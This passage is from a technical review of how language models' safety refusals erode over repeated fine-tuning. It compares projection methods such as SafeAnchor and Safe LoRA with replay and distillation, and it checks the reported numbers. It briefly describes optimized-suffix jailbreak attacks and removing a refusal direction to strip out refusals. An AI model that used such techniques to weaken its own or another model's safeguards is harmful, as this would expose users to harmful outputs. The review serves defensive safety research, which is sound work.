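- **Unprotected directions.** The smaller eigenvalues of F aren't exactly zero, so moving along their directions does some damage. This grows as t², which can exceed t⁴ early in training.
- **Higher-order terms.** The formula ½ΔᵀFΔ is accurate only for small changes.
- **Rotation.** F depends on the weights, so the sensitive subspace can turn away from the one that P blocks.

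A safety loss of 16(s − u²/4)² gives a simple example of the sensitive direction rotating. At the start, the loss is sensitive only to s, so a fixed projector holds s at 0. As fine-tuning moves u from 0 to 1, the safety loss rises as u⁴ to reach 1, and the sensitive direction turns by about 27 degrees. A fourth-power law can therefore appear under projection too, though this one comes from the shape of the safety loss, while the theorem's comes from the shape of the fine-tuning loss.

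In an appendix, Springer and colleagues bound how far the sensitive subspace can rotate. They subtract the possible effect of this rotation from the drift they predicted, so their conclusion holds only if the drift is larger than that effect. This extends the result for unprojected training, but it doesn't show that rotation makes a fixed projector fail.

Their warning about snapshots is still partly right. Checking that a dataset's first gradient avoids the sensitive directions does not make unconstrained training safe, and a projector based on the Fisher matrix can go out of date as the weights move. But the claim that curvature inevitably returns the weights to the original sensitive subspace is false for any method that projects every update. Exact input-side projection also avoids rotation, but only for inputs inside the stored subspace.

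### What the curvature experiments tested

Springer and colleagues didn't train any models with projection, so their experiments don't test the claim about null-space methods. They also didn't measure the curvature coupling, which they say would take too much computation, or check whether safety loss grows as t⁴.

Their first experiment found that the Fisher matrix for 100 safe answers has a few large eigenvalues and many small ones. This supports the first condition, but the number of answers again limits the matrix's rank, and they did not compare safety with another skill.

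The second experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and gave each finished update Δ an overlap score, a compressed version of ΔᵀFΔ. Under full fine-tuning, bad medical advice and risky financial advice had overlap scores similar to those of openly harmful data, and benign datasets scored much lower. Earlier researchers had selected one set of 100 Alpaca examples for its tendency to weaken safety. Fine-tuning on it raised Llama's harmfulness rating from 1.11 to 3.70, but its overlap score didn't clearly stand out from those of the benign sets.

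Under LoRA, overlap had no clear relationship with harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new strong directions to the weights, which makes the original Fisher matrix a less reliable guide. If so, this is a problem for projectors built from that matrix, because many people fine-tune language models with LoRA. Springer and colleagues also present the overlap score as a way to predict damage in advance, but computing it requires the finished update.

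After LoRA training on dialogue summaries or math problems, Llama's harmfulness rating was 1.10, practically the same as before, so the ratings don't support the idea that damage is unavoidable either. Qwen's rating rose from 1.24 to 3.63 after training on the same math problems. The damage depends heavily on the model, but the experiments don't show whether curvature explains the difference.

### Measured drift of refusal directions

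Du and colleagues measured how the refusal direction rotates in activation space during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 chat models for ten passes over a mixture of reasoning problems and general dialogue, recomputed the direction at several checkpoints, and compared it with the original. The direction kept rotating throughout training, most sharply in the first pass, and always drifted strongly in the layers close to the output. Their penalty reduced both the drift and the loss of safety. This supports a causal link but doesn't establish one, because the penalty also restricts the activations in general, and the strongest version of the method adds 1,000 safety examples.

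*Fail-Closed Alignment* offers some evidence that safety directions are stable. In each finished model, seven or eight of the directions identified during training still responded more to harmful requests than to harmless ones. But that was alignment training, which presumably kept reinforcing refusals, and training on a customer's dataset usually doesn't.

Drift alone doesn't mean a model has become less safe. Cao and colleagues found that even in models that kept refusing, activations at the last position before the answer moved by a median of 0.84 times the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Fine-tuning on answers changes activations at this position whether or not it affects safety, so a trainer can't tell harmless adaptation from damage by measuring only how far they moved.

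None of these measurements shows how much the directions would turn under projection.

### When recognition survives but refusal fails

Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in these directions as in their probes. In models whose refusals had weakened, the refusal direction kept only 43% of its original separation when measured just before the answer, while the harm direction kept 101% when measured at the end of the request.

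The change was largest for the requests that the models went on to answer. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 the average harmful one, these were at 0.95 at the end of the request and had fallen to a median of 0.39 just before the answer. Requests that the models still refused had a median of 0.62 at that later point. In one Llama model, a request for tools to scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model answered it. A request about stealing personal information stayed near 0.97, and the model refused.

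Guo and colleagues call this broken link between recognition and refusal a failure of routing. They decoded each layer's activations into words and found that after fine-tuning, the refusal signal still rose in the later layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and higher. Starting the reply with "I'm sorry", without changing any weights, cut the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one safety-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another.

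It is less clear where in the network the routing fails. Guo and colleagues point to the final layer, because replacing the fine-tuned model's final-layer activation with the original model's restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. But this replacement would restore the refusal wherever the routing failed, since the final-layer activation carries the combined output of all the earlier layers and feeds almost directly into the choice of the first word. Cao and colleagues found that models with weakened refusals began to diverge from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, so protecting only the last few layers would probably miss much of the change.

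Guo and colleagues also found that after fine-tuning on 100 examples, the largest Fisher eigenvalue in one part of the final layer grew by a factor of 11.2 for safety and 1.2 for science questions. They see this sharpening as the reason refusals are fragile, but it could equally be a symptom. They computed the Fisher matrix from gradients of the log-probability of refusing, which shrink as refusal becomes certain. In a simple choice between refusing and complying, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusing. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the squared gradient becomes 100 times larger even if nothing else about the model has changed.

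If a projection method's calibration set stores activations only from the words of harmful requests, the method protects the part of the mechanism that fine-tuning mostly leaves alone. The set also needs activations from the positions between the request and the answer, and probably from the first words of the refusal. Protecting these added positions will also preserve some over-refusal. In the original models, the probe at the last position before the answer flagged 47% to 83% of a set of harmless prompts written to look harmful, while the probe at the end of the request flagged 1% to 6%.

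### What refreshing can fix

Refreshing the protected subspace directly addresses rotation. In the curved example with safety loss 16(s − u²/4)², suppose the trainer computes a projector at the start and recomputes it at equal intervals as u moves from 0 to 1. With n projectors in total, the final safety loss is 1/n². The loss is 1 with only the original projector, 0.25 with one refresh halfway through, and 0.01 with ten projectors.

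Refreshing the protected directions only between customers' datasets may be too late. Cao and colleagues tracked 200-step runs that ended with weakened refusals. After 25 steps, the probe just before the answer had lost half of its separation, compared with 55% by the end of the run. Compliance with harmful requests had risen by 9 percentage points, out of an eventual 22. If drift under projection follows a similar course, refreshes need to be most frequent early in each run.

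Re-estimating a direction also can't recover a signal that has become weaker. Cao and colleagues fitted a new probe to each model with weakened refusals. Just before the answer, the new probe recovered 67% of the original separation, compared with 38% for the original probe. Some of the apparent loss was therefore a signal that had moved, which re-estimation could find, but even the new probe didn't recover the remaining third of the separation.

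A refresh also preserves any damage already done. In the example with one refresh, the safety loss is 0.06 at the halfway point. The new projector preserves the error that caused that loss, and the second half of the run adds an equal error.

This mistake is worst when the current model writes the responses in its own calibration set. If it has started to comply with some harmful requests, the refresh will store and protect the activations from those harmful answers. The trainer should keep the original refusals and run them through the current model, which updates the activations without changing the text. Even then, if fine-tuning has lowered the chance of a particular refusal from 99% to 60%, a perfect refresh will hold it at 60%.

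Restoring the original behavior takes a separate training step toward a fixed standard, such as the original model's refusals or its output probabilities. This step may be small, since the model still recognizes harmful requests. Guo and colleagues needed only 50 safety examples to repair refusals after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless ones. Before computing a new projector, a trainer should therefore compare the current model's attack success and over-refusal rates with those of the original and fix whichever has worsened.

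## Tests of safety over repeated fine-tuning

Very few researchers have measured safety over three or more rounds of fine-tuning. The longest such test of a projection method seems to be the five-round test in *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026). The method, also called SafeAnchor, combines projection with three other safeguards.

### How SafeAnchor works

SafeAnchor protects directions in the space of the LoRA weights, B and A:

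1. Before the first round, the trainer takes 500 calibration examples, some of them harmful prompts with refusals and some harmless prompts with helpful answers. From these they compute a Fisher matrix for each adapter and keep the top eigenvectors that hold 90% of its total.
2. During training, the trainer removes most or all of the task gradient along those directions. If V holds the protected directions as columns, the gradient g becomes g − (1 − α)VVᵀg. The number α is 0 in adapters where the Fisher matrix is large and rises toward 1 where it is small, so the second group gets weaker protection.
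3. The trainer also penalizes changes in the model's outputs on the calibration prompts, compared with its outputs at the end of the previous round. This part of the gradient skips the projection.
4. After each round, the trainer tests the model on 200 other harmful prompts. If the refusal rate has dropped more than 5% below its original value, they run 200 extra training steps on a mixture of safety examples and the current task.
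5. The trainer then refreshes the subspace. They compute new directions on the updated model, merge them with the old ones, and keep the strongest directions in the merged set.

Steps 3 and 4 reuse stored safety examples, so SafeAnchor is partly a replay method.

Guo, Wu and Yiu fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical exam questions, then legal reasoning, then code, making three passes over 5,000 examples for each. In an appendix, they added finance and science. Their safety score is the average of three percentages: refusals on HarmBench (a public set of harmful requests), truthful answers on TruthfulQA, and 100 minus a measure of social bias. The table shows the mean score over five random seeds.

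| Method | Original | Medical | Legal | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples in the data | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor kept 89% of the original score after five rounds, and ordinary LoRA kept 27%. SafeGrad, which removes conflicts with a safety gradient at every step, had very low harmfulness scores in its developers' one-round tests, but here it lost 37 points over five rounds. A good result after one round therefore doesn't show that a method works over many rounds.

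SafeAnchor also kept its advantage when Guo, Wu and Yiu attacked the models after the third round by adding automatically optimized strings of text to 100 harmful prompts. The SafeAnchor model refused 78.4% of the prompts, compared with 54.6% for SafeGrad and 31.2% for ordinary LoRA. The attack used only 20 optimization steps instead of the usual 500, so a full attack would probably succeed more often against all three.

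On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the score fell from 88.7 to 82.6 over three rounds with SafeAnchor and to 39.2 with ordinary LoRA.

### How much of the benefit comes from projection

The next table shows the effect of adding SafeAnchor's parts one at a time. All figures are for Llama-2-7B-Chat after three rounds, and the task score averages medical, legal and coding tests.

| Version | Safety | Task score |
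|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Strict projection (α = 0) | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Relaxed projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Relaxed projection and output penalty | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| Full SafeAnchor, with triggered replay | 85.2 | 61.4 |
| Full SafeAnchor without refreshing | 80.1 | 61.0 |

Strict projection alone prevented 75% of the safety loss, which is the best evidence so far that projection can protect safety for more than one round of fine-tuning. However, it improved the task score by 4.4 fewer points than ordinary LoRA did, an 18% smaller gain.

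That loss is surprisingly large given how little the projection blocks. A rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 weights, and SafeAnchor protected only about eight directions in that space. Eight random directions would hold 0.006% of a gradient's squared length on average. The protected directions must matter far more than that to the medical, legal and coding tasks, so the difficulty is that safety and the tasks depend on overlapping directions, not that too few directions are left for the tasks.

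### Why safety still falls

SafeAnchor lost 1.6, 2.7, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.8 points in its five rounds. Running out of capacity can't explain these losses, because an adapter would have room for more than 16,000 rounds even if every refresh added eight completely new directions.

Rotation of the protected directions explains part of the loss. Guo, Wu and Yiu compared these directions before and after each round and found mean cosine similarities of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.87. Between the original model and the model after three rounds, the similarity was 0.82, so roughly a third of the later directions' squared length lay outside the original subspace. Without refreshing the directions, the model lost 11.3 points in three rounds instead of 6.2.

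However, the refresh can leave part of both the old and new directions unprotected. Suppose an old direction and its replacement have a cosine of 0.9. Merging them gives one direction halfway between the two, which holds 95% of the pair's energy, and another that holds the remaining 5%. The 90% threshold discards the second, so the trainer protects only the halfway direction, which misses 5% of the squared length of each original direction. Pairs are merged this way whenever their cosine is above 0.8, which also explains why the number of protected directions stayed close to eight throughout. The steady count therefore isn't evidence that safety keeps using the same eight directions.

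Refreshing between rounds also can't help with changes during a round, and LoRA makes such changes likely. The model's outputs depend on the product BA, and B usually starts at zero, so small changes to A have no effect at first and the first Fisher matrix contains no information about A. For example, suppose A has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), B is (0, 0), and safety depends on the input (1, 0). The Fisher matrix will protect only the first entry of B. Training can then raise the second entry to 1 and change the second row of A to (0.5, 1), which shifts the output on the safety input by 0.5 even though the projection worked as designed. Freezing A, as InfLoRA does, would prevent this.

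Two simpler explanations, that the energy threshold was too low or the calibration set too small, look less important. Raising the threshold from 90% to 95% improved safety by 0.7 points but lowered the task score by 1.6. Doubling the calibration set to 1,000 examples improved safety by 0.2 points. Adding different kinds of examples might help more, because refusals and helpful answers may not cover truthfulness and bias, which make up two thirds of the safety score.

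The optimizer may also have caused some of the loss. SafeAnchor's algorithm projects the gradient and then takes a plain gradient step, but the experiments used AdamW, which can turn a projected gradient back toward protected directions. Guo, Wu and Yiu don't report how far the adapters moved along those directions, a measurement that would show whether this happened.

SafeAnchor does little to reverse safety losses, whatever their cause. Its output penalty compares the model with the previous round's model, and its refresh re-estimates the directions on the current model, so neither corrects a loss from an earlier round. Only the triggered replay uses the original model as its reference, and it starts only after the refusal rate has fallen by 5%.

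### What ten or twenty rounds might look like

Nobody has tested SafeAnchor beyond five rounds, so the table extrapolates its results to 10 and 20 rounds in two ways. The first assumes that the score keeps falling by the average of 1.96 points per round, and the second assumes that each round removes about 2.2% of the remaining score.

| Assumption | After 5 rounds (measured) | After 10 (extrapolated) | After 20 (extrapolated) |
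|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of points lost each round | 81.6 | 71.8 | 52.2 |
| Same percentage lost each round | 81.6 | 72.9 | 58.1 |

On either assumption, 20 rounds with SafeAnchor would leave the model about as safe as two or three rounds of ordinary LoRA would. That would be a large improvement but still a poor result for a model that someone plans to update every month.

Five data points are a weak basis for predicting results over twenty rounds. A straight line through the ordinary LoRA results would reach zero in round 7, but the drop per round had already started to shrink by round 4, so the line may overstate the decline. Early results can also understate it, as with AlphaEdit, where editing looked stable at first and degraded later. Triggered replay should stop a long decline if it works as described.

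The pattern of decline hints at how the damage builds up. If damage grew with the square of the weights' total movement, five rounds in the same direction would do 25 times as much damage as one, while five unrelated movements would do about five times as much. SafeAnchor lost 6.1 times as many points in five rounds as in one, which is much closer to the figure for unrelated movements, although a safety score needn't change in proportion to a loss function. There is also no sign of the fourth-power growth that the curvature theorem suggests for unprotected training. Ordinary LoRA lost 2.3 times as much in two rounds as in one, not 16 times, though the theorem covers only the start of a single run.

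The change in refusal rate is also hard to infer from these scores, because the round-by-round results don't report truthfulness, bias and refusal separately. SafeAnchor's 9.8-point drop would mean that the refusal rate fell by 29 points if truthfulness and bias stayed the same, or by 9.8 points if all three parts of the score fell equally.

### Problems with the SafeAnchor results

Several of the reported numbers are hard to reconcile with one another or with other published figures.

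The starting score of 91.4 looks too high. Even with perfect refusals and no measured bias, a model would need 74.2% on TruthfulQA to reach it. Meta's paper, *Llama 2* (2023), reports 57.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, or 60.6% if uninformative answers also count, which would limit the starting score to 85.7 or 86.9. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (2024) reports 45% on a multiple-choice version of the test, which would lower the limit to 81.7. Guo, Wu and Yiu may have scored TruthfulQA differently, but even the larger Llama 2 chat models didn't reach 74.2% in Meta's tests.

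The Mistral score has a similar problem. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured an attack success rate of 52.1% on HarmBench for the original Mistral-7B-Instruct. At that rate, the composite score couldn't exceed 82.6, well below the reported 88.7. The two teams used different judges and possibly different versions of the model, which could explain some of the gap.

The results reported for triggered replay don't fit the main results either. Guo, Wu and Yiu set the trigger threshold at 86.83, which is 95% of the composite score of 91.4. They report that two of the five runs fell below it after the code round and that replay brought those two back to an average of 89.0. The other three must have been above 86.83, so the average of all five should be at least 87.7, but the main table gives 85.2. The method's description bases the trigger on the refusal rate alone, so the replay figures and the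 main table may measure different things, but in that case the threshold shouldn't be calculated from the composite score.

Relaxing the projection, the central safeguard, raised safety from 79.6 to 82.4, which is a bad sign for the theory behind it. Relaxation lets more of the task gradient into the protected directions, so it should have improved learning and reduced safety. The increase is too large to be explained by random seeds, which changed the score by only about one point. Perhaps strict projection forced the model to make bigger changes elsewhere to learn the same task, and those changes did more harm. But protecting more directions, by raising the energy threshold, improved safety, which seems to count against that explanation.

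Guo, Wu and Yiu's paper also has two smaller discrepancies. Its five-round table gives the same average task score, 61.4, after the medical, legal and code rounds, although the model hadn't yet trained on law or code after the medical round. Those entries are probably copies of the final score, so they can't show whether learning got harder over the rounds. The paper also says that sequences ending with code tend to finish slightly less safe, but in its results those two sequences finished safest, at 85.2 and 85.0.

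The SafeAnchor paper doesn't report an over-refusal rate. SafeAnchor scored slightly higher than ordinary LoRA on a test of conversation quality (6.21 against 6.08), but that test wouldn't show whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

These problems affect the exact scores more than the ranking. A 36-point gap between strict projection and ordinary LoRA is unlikely to come from a mistake in the starting score. But the evidence for projection over several rounds depends heavily on this one study. Its code is public, but nobody seems to have published an independent replication. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite SafeAnchor but didn't rerun it.

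### Ordinary erosion over six task orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's own study is shorter, with three rounds, but it measures attack success and over-refusal separately. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Python code completion, summarization of German news, and science questions, with 5,000 examples in each dataset. They trained a new rank-16 adapter in each round, merged it into the model, and tested all six possible task orders.

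Every sequence of ordinary fine-tuning ended with a higher attack success rate than the original model had. Averaging the results over the six dataset orders separates the effect of the round from that of the dataset, because each dataset comes first, second and third equally often.

| Attack success rate (%) | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Range after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
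| Mistral-7B | 52.1 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 68.7 | 57.9–76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 33.5 | 19.6–52.1 |

Most of the damage came in the first round, which accounted for 17 of the 28 points Llama lost. In the SafeAnchor study, by contrast, ordinary LoRA lost more in each of the first three rounds than in the one before. Whether erosion speeds up or slows down evidently depends on the model, the data or the way researchers measure safety.

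The attack success rate depended heavily on which dataset came last. On Llama, it averaged 47.7% when the science questions came last, 30.9% when summarization did, and 22.1% when code did. When the science questions came first, they raised it only to 10.4%. The same data can therefore do much more damage to a model that has already been through two rounds of fine-tuning than to a freshly safety-trained one. Some rounds also repaired part of the earlier damage. In one Mistral sequence, training on code last lowered the attack success rate from 72.9% to 57.9%.

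These differences are much larger than the variation between random seeds. Three runs of one Llama sequence averaged 41.0% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A developer who tests only one order could therefore badly underestimate the risk. But order hardly mattered in the SafeAnchor study, where final scores ranged from 40.5 to 44.9 with ordinary LoRA and from 83.9 to 85.2 with SafeAnchor. The study's three datasets may have been more alike in their effects, and its composite score would hide some of the variation in refusals.

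Repeated fine-tuning can damage safety even when all the data comes from one dataset. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also split the code dataset into three parts and trained on them one after another, using 5,000 examples in total. Attack success rose by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama.

Safety training usually comes before repeated fine-tuning, which seems to be a bad order for preserving it. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) reports on models trained on two tasks in sequence, one teaching safety and the other a skill such as answering science questions. The models generally forgot the first task more when it was the safety task. When the skill came first, they largely retained it after safety training.

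### Refusal examples and distillation

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then tested three ways of using 500 stored examples, 350 of them harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. They mixed all 500 into the training data in every round. The first method trained the model on the text of the stored answers. The second, called distillation, trained it to match the original model's raw output scores on those answers. The third did both.

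The table shows results after three rounds, averaged over three task orders. Over-refusal is the refusal rate on the harder of the two sets of harmless prompts. The last two columns give the cosine similarity between the final refusal direction and the original one.

| Training | Mistral: attack success (%) | Mistral: over-refusal (%) | Llama: attack success (%) | Llama: over-refusal (%) | Mistral: similarity | Llama: similarity |
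|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 | 0.737 | 0.891 |
| Stored answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 | 0.718 | 0.827 |
| Distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 | 0.960 | 0.992 |

Training on the stored answers nearly eliminated harmful compliance, but the models also refused many more harmless requests. On the easier set of harmless prompts, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.8% to 24.9%.

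Distillation kept both models close to where they started. This was a good result for Llama, because the original model rarely complied with harmful requests, but it preserved an attack success rate of almost 50% for Mistral. Projection should also be limited by how safe the original model was.

The distillation results may also help explain SafeAnchor's steady decline. Distillation always used the original model as its target, whereas SafeAnchor's output penalty uses a new reference every round. After three rounds of distillation, Llama's attack success rate was slightly below its starting value. The two studies used different models and data, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it would be easy to test SafeAnchor with the original model as its reference.

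Using both signals reduced attack success in all six orders, to an average of 7.4% on Mistral and 1.1% on Llama. The benefit was smaller on another set of harmful requests, where Llama's rate was 4.7%, compared with 4.1% originally. When the stored examples contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, Mistral refused harmless prompts 11 to 15 percentage points less often in the two orders tested, but its attack success rate was one to six points higher.

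None of this noticeably hurt learning. In every version, Mistral's code completion score rose from 9.8 before training to between 53.2 and 54.1 by the end of training. You therefore couldn't tell from task scores that a model had begun to refuse most difficult harmless requests.

A smaller test on Gemma-2-9B, which used only one task order for most comparisons, gave similar results. Training on stored answers lowered attack success from 2.1% to 1.2% and raised over-refusal from 79.0% to 91.6%, while distillation left attack success at 2.1%.

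### What happened to the refusal direction

The similarity columns are relevant to a central assumption of some projection methods, that keeping a safety direction in place keeps the model safe. On Mistral, ordinary fine-tuning and training on stored answers rotated the refusal direction by almost the same amount, with cosines of 0.737 and 0.718. Yet the model complied with 69.6% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.0% after training on stored answers. The amount of rotation alone therefore doesn't show whether safety has improved or collapsed.

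Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also removed each final model's own refusal direction from its activations. This eliminated 69% of refusals in the original Llama model, 71% after distillation, and 6% after training on stored answers. The model trained on stored answers still refused nearly all harmful requests, so its refusals must have come to depend on something other than that direction. It could be several directions, or one that is easier to detect in another layer, since the researchers examined only one layer per model.

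When distillation preserved the direction, the model's behavior also stayed close to the original, which is the goal of projection methods. But training can also preserve refusals without protecting the original direction. If a trainer adds refusal examples between rounds, as SafeAnchor does when its replay is triggered, the model may start to refuse through a different mechanism, which the old protected directions may not cover. This is a good reason to refresh the subspace after any repair.

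### Safe LoRA after three rounds

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested Safe LoRA, a projection method that edits adapters after training. They applied the faster version of the projection, which also shrinks the update, to the adapters from ordinary fine-tuning.

On Llama, with a threshold of 0.5, Safe LoRA lowered the average attack success rate over three orders from 38.3% to 20.3%, compared with 5.8% for the original model. Over-refusal rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado describe this increase as a drawback of the method, but the original model had refused 72.4% of the same prompts. Safe LoRA therefore reversed 55% of the change in attack success and 53% of the change in over-refusal. It seems to have simply moved the model about halfway back to its original behavior.

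If so, Safe LoRA may also have undone about half of what the model learned. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't measure task scores after applying it, so their results can't show whether it removed the damage selectively.

On Mistral, Safe LoRA's effect depended on its threshold. At 0.5, average attack success was 72.4%, slightly worse than the 69.6% without Safe LoRA. In a separate test on one task order, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered attack success from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the original 52.1%. At 1.0, the method edits every update, so it may again have removed most of the fine-tuning. Neither result shows that Safe LoRA can separate safety damage from useful learning on this model.

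The experiment also wasn't a full test of applying Safe LoRA after each round. Each adapter was trained on top of the earlier, unedited adapters, and the researchers edited them all afterwards without retraining. In real use, the second round would start from a model that Safe LoRA had already edited, and its adapter could adjust to the edit. Guo, Wu and Yiu applied Safe LoRA after each round. In their test, it prevented 37% of the safety loss over three rounds and lost 20% of the gain in task score. Strict projection did better on both measures.

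### Other tests of three or more rounds

O-LoRA has done much better in one safety test than in another. Guo, Wu and Yiu found that it barely helped. After three rounds of fine-tuning, the safety score was 48.7 with O-LoRA and 43.6 with ordinary LoRA. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models first on general instructions, then on math, medical questions and reading comprehension. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate on HarmBench was 27.8% with ordinary LoRA and 10.0% with O-LoRA. On another set of harmful requests, O-LoRA cut the average attack success rate by roughly half or more on all three models.

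It isn't obvious why O-LoRA should protect safety, because the developer's safety training isn't in an adapter. Its penalty may help by restricting later updates in general. On Qwen2.5-7B, this restriction seems to have lowered the model's math score, which was 40.4% after the last round, compared with 64.5% for ordinary LoRA. But on the other two models, O-LoRA finished with better math scores than ordinary LoRA. The strength of the penalty has to be tuned, which may be one reason the two studies disagree.

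Bach and colleagues averaged their main safety results over the checkpoints after each round, so the results don't show a trend. For O-LoRA on Llama-3.1, the average on the second set was 23.3% with a standard deviation of 28 points, so the model must have been far less safe at some checkpoints than at others. They attribute this kind of variation to differences between the training stages. In two other task orders, the average was only 1.2% and 4.0%. They also tested elastic weight consolidation, which roughly halved attack success on Qwen2.5 but made little difference on Llama-3.1, where the HarmBench rate was 31.0%, slightly worse than with ordinary LoRA.

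The longest fine-tuning sequence with any safety measurement appears to be the eight rounds in *TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat on eight datasets of 5,000 examples each, then had GPT-4 compare the final models' answers to 178 prompts about hate speech with those of the original models. Most comparisons were ties, and the researchers concluded that the training had left safety largely unaffected. Other abilities suffered badly. With full fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school math problems fell from 26% to 3%.

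This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because hate speech is only one kind of harm and a count of ties doesn't give an attack success rate. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used three datasets from the same collection of eight, and in their tests Llama-3-8B's rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 5.8% to 33.5%. The newer model may be more fragile, but it seems at least as likely that a broader test would have found damage in the older models too.

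Wang, Zhang and colleagues included O-LoRA in a comparison of task performance but didn't measure its effect on safety. The longest published test of whether projection preserves refusals is therefore still five rounds, using one model and one order of tasks.

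## Replaying safety examples compared with projection

Replay, which keeps training the model on stored safety examples, is the main alternative to projection. GPM, a projection method, did slightly better than replay in Saha and colleagues' main image tests, but those tests supplied task labels that a chat model wouldn't have. A form of replay did better when one classifier had to choose among all the classes. These results give only a weak reason to prefer projection for protecting refusals.

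### Holding still or pulling back

Projection restricts where the weights can move, but it doesn't check how the model behaves. If some damage gets past the restriction, the projector then holds the model in its damaged state. Replay adds the safety examples to the loss, so each step follows the gradient

∇N(θ) + λ∇S(θ),

where N is the loss on the new data, S is the model's current loss on the stored safety examples, and λ sets their weight. As the model's behavior on those examples gets worse, ∇S usually grows and pushes back harder.

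Suppose safety depends on one weight, a, with a safety loss S = ½a², and the new data have a loss N = ½(a − 1)², which pulls a toward 1. Replay minimizes N + λS, so a settles at 1/(1 + λ), or 0.1 when λ = 9. An exact projection keeps a at 0, which is better for safety. But if the projection is inexact and a moves toward 1 by 0.02 each round, it reaches 0.1 after five rounds and 0.4 after 20, while replay keeps it at 0.1. Replay introduces some error immediately, but the error doesn't build up as long as the safety target stays fixed.

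Replay trains the behavior directly, so it also doesn't need safety to keep using the same directions. Like projection, though, it depends on the stored sample. *Replay on Demand* (2026), which adjusts the amount of replay during training, acknowledges that the method can react only to forgetting that raises the loss on the available replay data. If refusals about malware weaken without raising the loss on any stored example, replay won't restore them.

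### How the two methods relate in theory

In *The Ideal Continual Learner*, Peng and colleagues define a learner that never forgets. After the first task, it keeps the set K₁ of all weight settings that minimize the first loss. For each later task t, it searches only the set it already has:

Kₜ = the settings in Kₜ₋₁ that minimize the loss Lₜ.

If at least one setting solves every task, this constrained learner finds all such settings. Complete replay, which trains on all the tasks' data together, finds the same settings whatever positive weights the trainer gives the losses. But replay requires storing the old data, whereas for linear regression the constrained learner stores only one solution and a basis for the free directions, and this basis never grows.

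The methods give different results if the tasks conflict. Projection prioritizes the old task, whereas replay trades off performance on the two tasks according to the weights on their losses.

Peng and colleagues also compare how well the two approaches should work on unseen examples. Both bounds use an error term ζ(s), which shrinks roughly as 1/√s, where s is the number of examples. A learner that keeps each old task's loss below a ceiling stays within ζ of the best possible result on every task. For replay, they prove only that the total extra error across all tasks is at most the sum of the ζ terms. With ten tasks and equal terms, the constrained learner's extra error on safety is at most ζ, but replay's could be as high as 10ζ if all the extra error were on safety.

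This supports projection less than it seems to, because the stronger guarantee is for a ceiling on the current loss, and enforcing that ceiling requires the old examples. The ceiling is closer to SafeGrad, which recomputes a safety gradient at every step, than to a null space that the trainer computes once. The bounds are also too loose to be much use for language models. ζ is small only if there are far more examples than weights, and a trainer might have 500 safety examples and billions of weights. The proofs also assume that future requests resemble the stored ones, which is doubtful for safety.

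*Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of the data, that a network can forget a task despite replaying all of its data if the noise from later tasks outweighs the earlier task's signal.

### Replay in a fine-tuning service

Alssum and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of continual learning methods for preserving safety. Their setting is a fine-tuning service whose customers may upload harmful examples. They tested six methods:

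- Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to weights that mattered for safety training.
- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalizes changes in the model's last hidden layer on the customer's own data, so it needs no stored safety examples.
- Dark Experience Replay (DER) is the distillation that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado later tested, with the safety-trained model's output scores as the target.
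- Refresh Learning replays the text of stored refusals and adds a short unlearning step before each update.
- A-GEM trims the customer's gradient when it conflicts with the stored safety examples.
- MagMax merges models after training. For each weight, it keeps the larger of the changes from safety training and fine-tuning.

They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B with LoRA for three passes over 5,000 math problems, 5,000 movie-review sentences for sentiment classification, or 10,000 coding examples. Methods that used safety data had 250 stored safety examples when training on math or sentiment, and 500 when training on code. The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. It includes three existing defenses: SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the data; Lisa, which alternates between safety data and customer data; and Safe LoRA.

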